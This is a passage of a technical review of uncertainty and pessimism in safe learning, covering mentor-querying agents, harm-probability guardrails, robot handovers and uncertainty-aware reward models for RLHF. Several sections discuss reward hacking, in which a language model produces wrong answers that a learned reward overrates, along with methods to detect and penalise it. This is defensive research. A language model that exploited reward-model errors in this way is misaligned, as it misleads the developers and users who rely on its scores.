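The 2025 paper extends this from survival to reward, in environments where some states have no way back. Its regret compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so every step the agent spends in Hell can add to its regret. The bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so the average regret per step again falls to zero. The proof relies on the agent never seeing the payoffs, which means its guarantee holds whatever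 counts as a catastrophe. If the agent drifted into worse states than the mentor's, it would violate the guarantee for the case in which reaching those states is the catastrophe.

Neither result guarantees better performance than the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues cite a result by Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. But it requires a finite number of states and possible environments.

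An agent that stores only a low score cannot use any of these methods, because it has no signal for when to ask. If it asked about every action that scored below 0.40, it would keep asking about B forever, since more evidence that B is poor wouldn't raise its score. The agent will ask less often over time only if it decides when to ask using a quantity that falls as it learns, such as the width of the interval or the distance to earlier questions.

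### Cautious bounds on the probability of harm

A mentor may not be available for every decision. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider a guardrail that checks each proposed action and rejects it if the chance of harm might be too high. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. If nine members see no danger and the tenth sees a 50% chance of harm, the average is 5%. But the tenth member may be right, so only the highest prediction is a guaranteed upper bound on the chance of harm.

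To keep absurd theories from deciding everything, they include a theory only if it holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. The bound is then

$$P(\text{harm}\mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i\in I^{\alpha}} P(\text{harm}\mid \text{theory } i)$$

where $I^{\alpha}$ is the set of theories included. The bound holds at all times at once with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability. If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a simpler rule also works eventually. It uses the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, though the proof doesn't say how much data this takes.

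Suppose the four models in the earlier table estimate the new action's chance of harm as 1%, 1%, 2% and 90%. The weighted average is 3.8%. With α = 0.1, the bound excludes the fourth model and is 2%, which is below the average. With α = 0.02, the bound includes the fourth model and is 90%.

Unlike an ordinary conservative value, this bound keeps harm separate from reward, but it does not distinguish danger from ignorance. A bound of 90% could mean that every model predicts harm, or that only one does and the agent gives that model a probability of 3%. The agent can tell these cases apart if it also keeps the weighted average of the models' predictions, which would be near 90% in the first case and is 3.8% in the second. It should avoid the action in the first case and find out more about the action in the second.

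Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit with ten arms that explodes, ending the episode, if a reward is too high. Each episode lasts up to 25 steps. A hidden list of ten bits determines the average rewards, so there are 1,024 possible theories. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

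With 1,024 equally likely theories, the formal guarantee reaches 95% confidence only when α is below about 0.00005, and very small values of α blocked nearly every action. At larger values, the bound held more often than guaranteed, but mostly for fairly safe actions. It was usually too low for actions with a true 50% chance of harm. The test is hard for any guardrail because the most rewarding arms are also the most likely to explode. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths when it accepted a 10% risk per action, because taking that risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of dying.

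Bengio and colleagues list a guardrail's rejection of harmless actions as an open problem. They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's work. The guardrail can't itself produce evidence against a theory that wrongly predicts harm, but a demonstration can provide it.

### An untrained handover spot

Unfamiliar situations also arise when another agent changes the environment. In *Leave It Better Than Found*, Gomez Andreu, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of robots that had never trained together. In a simulated warehouse, the first robot brings an object to one of three handover spots, and the second picks it up and shelves it. The second robot shares its value function, so the first can choose the spot that suits the second robot best.

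In two versions of the task, the second robot had trained only with the left and right spots. Its value function assigned high values to the area between them, although in one version the robot could not pick anything up from the centre. It also assigned high values to places outside all three spots, where no handover was possible. Training included no conservative penalty, so ignorance made the values too high instead of too low.

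To correct for this, the researchers measured the average distance $\bar d$ from a proposed state w to the five nearest states in a sample of the second robot's training data. They multiplied the value by 1 − b, where

$$b(w) = \frac{\bar d(w)-\tau}{d_{\max}-\tau}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. They set τ and $d_{\max}$ so that 95% of the sampled training states have distances below τ and 99.9% have distances below $d_{\max}$. The value keeps its full weight in familiar states and loses all of it in very unfamiliar ones. The table gives the second robot's success rate, averaged over six random seeds.

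| Task | First robot ignores the second | Value function alone | Value function with weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, centre unusable | 49.8% | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| Warehouse, centre usable but untrained | 85.4% | 73.9% | 98.2% |
| Warehouse, standard version | 99.3% | 58.3% | 99.8% |
| Robot arm on a moving base | 32.7% | 93.8% | 81.2% |

In the warehouse, the first robot did worse when it trusted the value function everywhere than when it ignored the second robot. The weight fixed this without changing the second robot's training, because the first robot received the value and the training states separately.

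Applying the weight makes ignorance and poor value indistinguishable again. Gomez Andreu and colleagues scale the values so that 0 is the lowest return in a set of test runs, so a completely unfamiliar state scores the same as the worst known result. The first robot therefore avoids the centre whether or not the second can use it. This does little harm in the warehouse, where two familiar spots are available. The robot arm had trained only with objects in a cone in front of it, but its values happened to be informative outside the cone too. Discarding those values lowered its success rate by about 13 percentage points.

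### When the agent does not notice the change

The weight works because the untrained spot is far from the training data in the robots' description of the environment. Suppose someone blocks the left spot after training, and the description records only the object's position. An object on the left would look exactly as it did in training, so b would be 0 and the first robot would rely fully on an outdated value. A stronger penalty would not help because it would multiply an uncertainty of zero.

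Asking for help has the same weakness, because an agent that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one doesn't ask. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3.1 mm spot normally carries about the same risk as a 3 mm one, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the agent needs to represent the two as far apart. Their guarantees assume that the agent measures such distances perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they call a major open problem. Existing detectors are far from perfect. DOSER's caught 58% of moderately altered actions, so an agent that met five of them would miss at least one about 93% of the time if the misses were independent. The agent can at least learn from a miss when the harm is reversible, but a single miss can be enough to cause irreversible harm.

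An agent can guard against some changes without detecting them by giving old evidence less weight. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) applies this idea to SafeOpt. Its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, treats observations as similar only if they are close in both time and action. If an action's value today has a correlation of 0.9 with its value a month ago, an exact measurement from a month ago leaves 44% of the original uncertainty. An action that has not been tried recently can therefore drop out of the safe set even if nothing has gone wrong. This protects against gradual change at about the rate the designer assumed, but not against sudden change, such as someone blocking a spot this morning.

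## How does the problem arise when language models are trained on learned rewards?

The warehouse robots went wrong when a value function was used outside the situations it had been trained on. Training a language model on human preferences carries a similar risk, because optimising the model against a learned reward can push it towards answers unlike any that people have judged.

### Fitting a reward to human choices

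The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number r for each answer. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give the standard assumption about how rewards relate to choices:

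$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

A reward difference of 1 means that people choose the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The developers next train the language model, which is now the policy, to produce answers with high r. They usually subtract from r β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The prompt is the state, and the whole answer is a single action. As in the three-action example, there are no later states to value, so the uncertainty concerns only the reward.

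Searching for high scores favours answers that the reward model overrates, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. Researchers call this reward hacking. Suppose 1% of a language model's answers are wrong but score higher than every correct one. If developers draw 512 answers and keep the one with the highest score, it will be one of these wrong answers 99.4% of the time.

Reward models can be unreliable even on ordinary answers. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely varying scores to one factual answer about who created Superman.

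Here too, the natural remedy of penalizing uncertainty cannot separate bad solutions from those that are only unfamiliar. A wrong solution padded with impressive-looking steps may be unlike the training data, and so may a correct solution that uses a method no rater has seen. If the reward model scores both highly but with high uncertainty, the penalty lowers both scores.

### One distribution, two scores

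Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single reward with a probability distribution over rewards. They derive two scores from it:

$$\tilde r_{\text{pess}} = -\beta\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big], \qquad \tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

The pessimistic score is calculated by imagining an adversary who may replace the believed distribution with a worse one, at a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the two. If the reward $r$ were known, the ideal policy would multiply an answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale. The optimistic score uses the average of this factor over the possible rewards. High rewards dominate that average, so uncertainty raises the score.

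If the distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the scores are

$$\tilde r_{\text{pess}} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}, \qquad \tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The table compares two answers at β = 0.1.

| Answer | μ | σ | Pessimistic score | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.25 |
| Ordinary | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

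The two answers tie on their pessimistic scores, just as B and C did. Yet if the two distributions are accurate and independent, the unusual answer is better about 90% of the time. If the starting model produces both answers equally often, a policy trained on the pessimistic scores would too. A policy trained on the means would produce the unusual answer about 55 times as often as the other, and one trained on the optimistic scores would produce it about 3,000 times as often.

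Several existing rules for combining an ensemble of reward models are special cases of the pessimistic score. The score approaches the ensemble's mean as β grows and the ensemble's lowest score as β shrinks to zero. Its Gaussian version is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which can be too harsh. If eight of ten reward models score an answer 1 and the other two score it 0, the exact pessimistic score at β = 0.1 is 0.16, but the Gaussian formula gives −0.09, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

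Using one β for both purposes also has the odd effect that raising β to keep the policy closer to its starting point makes the policy less cautious about uncertain rewards. At β = 1, the penalties in the table shrink to 0.045 and 0.005. Hahami and colleagues note that the two coefficients can differ, and they set them equal only for simplicity.

Their paper is purely theoretical, and the formula is hard to apply precisely with a small ensemble. With five reward models, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. The unusual answer's penalty of 0.45 would then have a typical error of about 0.32, so the order of the two answers could easily depend on chance.

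### Choosing among many answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, add a penalty for unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and use its prediction error as the uncertainty:

$$\text{score} = r - \lambda\,\lVert \text{predicted features} - \text{actual features}\rVert^2$$

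The language model itself, Llama 3.2 3B, generated the typical answers to the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then tested the method on new GSM8K problems and on two harder benchmarks, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. The table gives accuracy at N = 512, with the best accuracy at any N in brackets.

| Benchmark | Reward only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
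| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 80.3% (81.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 22.1% (22.9%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical answer worked best. This suggests that the reward model's scores were a poor indicator of correctness there and that typical answers were more often correct.

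Part of the benefit probably came from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number in a fixed format, and answers that ignored this tended to look unusual. In one example, a long, wrong answer that broke the format fell from first of 1,000 by reward to 996th after the penalty. For another question, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. The penalty can move typical good answers up the ranking as well as move bad ones down.

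Yu and colleagues report net accuracy and do not count the correct answers that the penalty displaced, but their figures allow a rough bound. On GSM8K at N = 512, accuracy was 9.6 points higher with the penalty. The combined rule was still wrong on 18.9% of problems, and the reward alone may have got anywhere from none to all of those right.

The uncertainty measure also depends on how limited the predictor is. A larger predictor matched the features better but gave slightly lower accuracy, apparently because it learned to predict the features of unusual answers too. When the predictor was trained to match a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

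Miao and colleagues offer more direct evidence about which answers are unusual. Their reward model compresses each answer into a representation that mainly keeps what is relevant to human preference. In this representation, they measured how far answers lay from those the model gave before reinforcement learning, allowing for how much those earlier answers normally vary. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, hacked answers were clear outliers, while normal answers from the trained policy stayed close to the original ones. Standard reward models did not show this pattern. If the separation holds generally, penalizing distance in this representation would remove exploits with little harm to good answers.

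GPT-4 used a list of common patterns to decide which answers were hacked, so a trick it did not recognise would have counted as normal. The researchers did not separately test good but unusual answers. They compared policies trained with and without the distance penalty. With Llama 2 7B on a helpfulness benchmark, GPT-4 preferred the penalised policy's answer 28% of the time and the other policy's 24%, with ties in the rest. On a harmlessness benchmark, the split was 39% to 16%. These figures don't show whether the penalised policy lost any comparisons because the penalty had suppressed a good unusual answer.

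### Pessimism without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The policy still implies a reward for each answer. Up to a constant for each prompt, this reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability after training to its probability before. DPO can therefore overrate answers too, and the quality of the policy's answers often falls if training goes on too long.

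*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, a pessimistic version of Direct Preference Optimization. It splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one policy on each. An answer's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it. The table shows an example with two policies, leaving out a correction that puts them on a common scale.

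| Answer | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Average | Minimum, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

PEPO turns Y from the least likely answer into the most likely because the policies agree on it. PEPO treats X the same way whether its 0.6 came from a mistake in the first part of the data or from a few informative comparisons that only that part contained.

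Barla and colleagues prove, for finite sets of prompts and answers, that PEPO, like the pessimistic methods for fixed datasets, needs data covering only one good policy. Unlike earlier pessimistic versions of DPO, it does not require knowledge of the behaviour policy. This is useful because many preference datasets contain answers from proprietary models whose probabilities are unavailable.

On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares two models' answers to the same instructions, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few rounds of training and then fell, while PEPO's rose and levelled off once the ensemble was large enough. At its best round, PEPO's win rate was 76.1% for a Llama model and 87.2% for Mistral 7B, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two earlier pessimistic methods. Two or three policies were enough, and larger ensembles made two of the models worse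 because each policy then had less data.

A win rate combines the gains from avoiding bad answers with the losses from suppressing good ones, and Barla and colleagues do not separate the two. PEPO draws an exact sample by taking an answer from one policy and then accepting or rejecting it. It accepts half the samples in the table's example and fewer when the policies disagree more, so an application could use the rejection rate as a measure of disagreement. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could reply "I do not know" after too many rejections, which would use the uncertainty to abstain instead of only to lower a score.

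### Scoring each step of a solution

Some reward models score a partial solution by the probability that it will lead to a correct answer. Developers call them process reward models and use them to choose among solutions to mathematics problems. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error in such a score into two parts:

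$$r - q_{\text{use}} = \underbrace{(r - q_{\text{train}})}_{\text{reward-model error}} + \underbrace{(q_{\text{train}} - q_{\text{use}})}_{\text{policy mismatch}}$$

Here $q_{\text{train}}$ is the true chance of success if the policy that generated the training data finishes the solution, and $q_{\text{use}}$ is the chance if the policy in use finishes it. Suppose the reward model predicts 0.8, $q_{\text{train}}$ is 0.7, and $q_{\text{use}}$ is only 0.5 because the policy in use is weaker. The total error of 0.3 is 0.1 from the reward model plus 0.2 from the difference between the two policies.

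Qiao and colleagues call both parts uncertainty, but the two need different remedies. More data from the strong policy would reduce the first part and leave the second unchanged. The mismatch also tends to make the score too high, because developers often generate training data with a stronger policy than the one they later use. Lowering the score to correct this bias need not involve any caution about the unknown.

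Their method trains an ensemble and gives more weight to members that, based on held-out data, seem reliable for the current partial solution. It then shifts weight towards lower predictions by multiplying each member's weight by $e^{-r_m/\beta_2}$, where $r_m$ is the member's prediction and $\beta_2$ sets the strength of the shift. If two equally reliable members predict 0.9 and 0.5, and $\beta_2$ is 0.4, the combined score falls from 0.70 to 0.61. If both predict 0.70, the score stays at 0.70 for any $\beta_2$. All the members learn from the same strong policy, so they may agree on a score that is too high for the weaker policy, and the reweighting would then not lower it.

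The researchers tested the method on four benchmarks of questions about images, many of them mathematical. The average squared error of its predicted success rates (the Brier score) was 0.173, compared with 0.209 for a standard process reward model. A second score, which measures overestimation, fell from 0.195 to 0.148. If this second score counts only the squared overestimates, as its name and values suggest, the rest of the Brier score comes from underestimates. That part rose from about 0.015 to 0.026, with increases on all four benchmarks. The method therefore seems to have undervalued good partial solutions more than the standard model did, though its total error was smaller.

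When the method chose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 55.0% for the standard model and 51.8% for a single solution. Without the shift towards lower predictions, accuracy was 55.7%, so pessimism added only about 0.8 points. Among the recent experiments on language models, these figures come closest to measuring what is lost through caution, but they don't show how many good solutions the method rejected.

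### When raters disagree

A reward can also be uncertain because people disagree about an answer. This uncertainty is aleatoric, so it differs from the model's ignorance. Suppose 1,000 people rate an answer, and half give it 1 and half give it 0. The ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, but their average has a standard error of only about 0.016.

Using the wrong σ in the pessimistic formula changes the score greatly. At β = 0.1, the answer scores about 0.50 if σ is the standard error and −0.75 if it is the spread of opinion. A developer may have good reasons to avoid divisive answers, but that is a decision about whose preferences should count, and the developer should not make it by accident through a penalty meant for unfamiliar answers.

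Pairwise comparisons can completely hide disagreement between raters. If half the raters strongly prefer the first answer and half strongly prefer the second, the standard reward model learns to score the two equally, just as it would if every rater were indifferent and chose at random. With enough comparisons, every model in an ensemble will do this, so the ensemble's disagreement will be close to zero even where the raters disagree strongly.

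Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures the two quantities separately and then merges them. The experiments use small grids and simulated robots instead of language models. With the weights Singha chose, an action's score is

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h}$$

where μ is the average estimate of an ensemble of value functions, $\sigma_m$ is their disagreement, and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among three simulated raters. An action with an estimate of 6 scores 3 if the ensemble's disagreement is 1 and the raters agree, and also if it is the other way round. A well-understood action worth 3, on which everyone agrees, gets the same score. Division also has the wrong effect on negative values, since an action worth −4 rises to −2 when the uncertainty is 1.

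The grids contain traps that give an attractive observed reward but count against the true objective. In the largest grid, the method reduced visits to traps by about 93%. However, one simulated rater was designed to give much noisier ratings at the traps than elsewhere, so disagreement between raters identified the traps. Real raters might agree about a trap because they all make the same mistake.

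Singha counts the traps the agent avoided but not the good actions it gave up. In the smallest grid, the agent's true return was −4.0, the same as it would get by wandering for all 40 steps with a penalty of 0.1 per step. Its observed return was 9.1, about what it would get by walking straight to the goal. These two figures are hard to reconcile, so they don't show whether the agent kept the useful behaviour while avoiding the traps.

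Banerjee and colleagues also use both kinds of uncertainty. They penalise changes to the policy more heavily where the reward has a high variance. In some tests, the variance comes from an ensemble. In others, it comes from a language model's estimate of the range of scores that a diverse population would give a text for its aesthetic value. They treat the midpoint of this range as the true reward, and a wide range represents divided opinion rather than ignorance of the average.

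Banerjee and colleagues' method is meant to reduce the risk of producing a policy worse than the starting one. In a simulation with three actions, this risk fell from 39% to 0.15%. They acknowledge that ignoring the variance may bring higher rewards when the estimates are accurate. In their tests with language models, the penalised policies' rewards varied less between training runs, but this doesn't measure how many good answers the penalty suppressed.

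### Asking raters about uncertain answers

Developers who can still collect ratings can also ask people to rate the unusual answer in the first table. Suppose they collect enough ratings to measure one answer's reward with a standard error of 0.1.

| Answer rated | Measured reward | Pessimistic score before | Pessimistic score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.755 |
| Unusual | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.215 |
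| Ordinary | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.375 |

Rating the unusual answer shows whether it is good or an exploit, and the new ratings can also improve the reward model's scores for similar answers. Rating the ordinary answer changes little. The pessimistic scores are equal, so they don't help the developers choose which answer to have rated, but the optimistic scores favour the unusual answer, at 1.25 against 0.45. The developers could therefore use the optimistic score to choose which answers to have rated and the pessimistic score to choose what the deployed model says.

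This requires σ to measure ignorance. If the developers used the spread of opinion instead, they would keep collecting ratings for the answer that had already divided 1,000 people, because more ratings would not reduce its spread.

Choosing comparisons in this way is established in robotics, where Sadigh and colleagues (2017) and Bıyık and colleagues (2019) used it to learn reward functions from fewer human judgements. Duan and colleagues (2025) applied active learning, in which the learner selects the examples to label, to process reward models. Xu and colleagues (2026) use the reward model's uncertainty to identify difficult cases, which a stronger language model then judges. This method also seeks another judgement instead of applying a penalty, though the stronger model may share some of the reward model's mistakes.

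Barla and colleagues note that many methods that collect feedback during training have no way to seek it on uncertain answers. They mention recent exceptions, including Tuyls and colleagues (2025), who add a bonus for uncertainty. They say it is an open question whether an ensemble like PEPO's would improve on these methods if it were used optimistically.

To measure directly how many good answers pessimism discards, people could rate a random sample of the answers that a penalty rejects. The experiments above with best-of-N selection, PEPO and process rewards did not include this step. The same ratings could then serve as training data in the region where the reward model has the least data.
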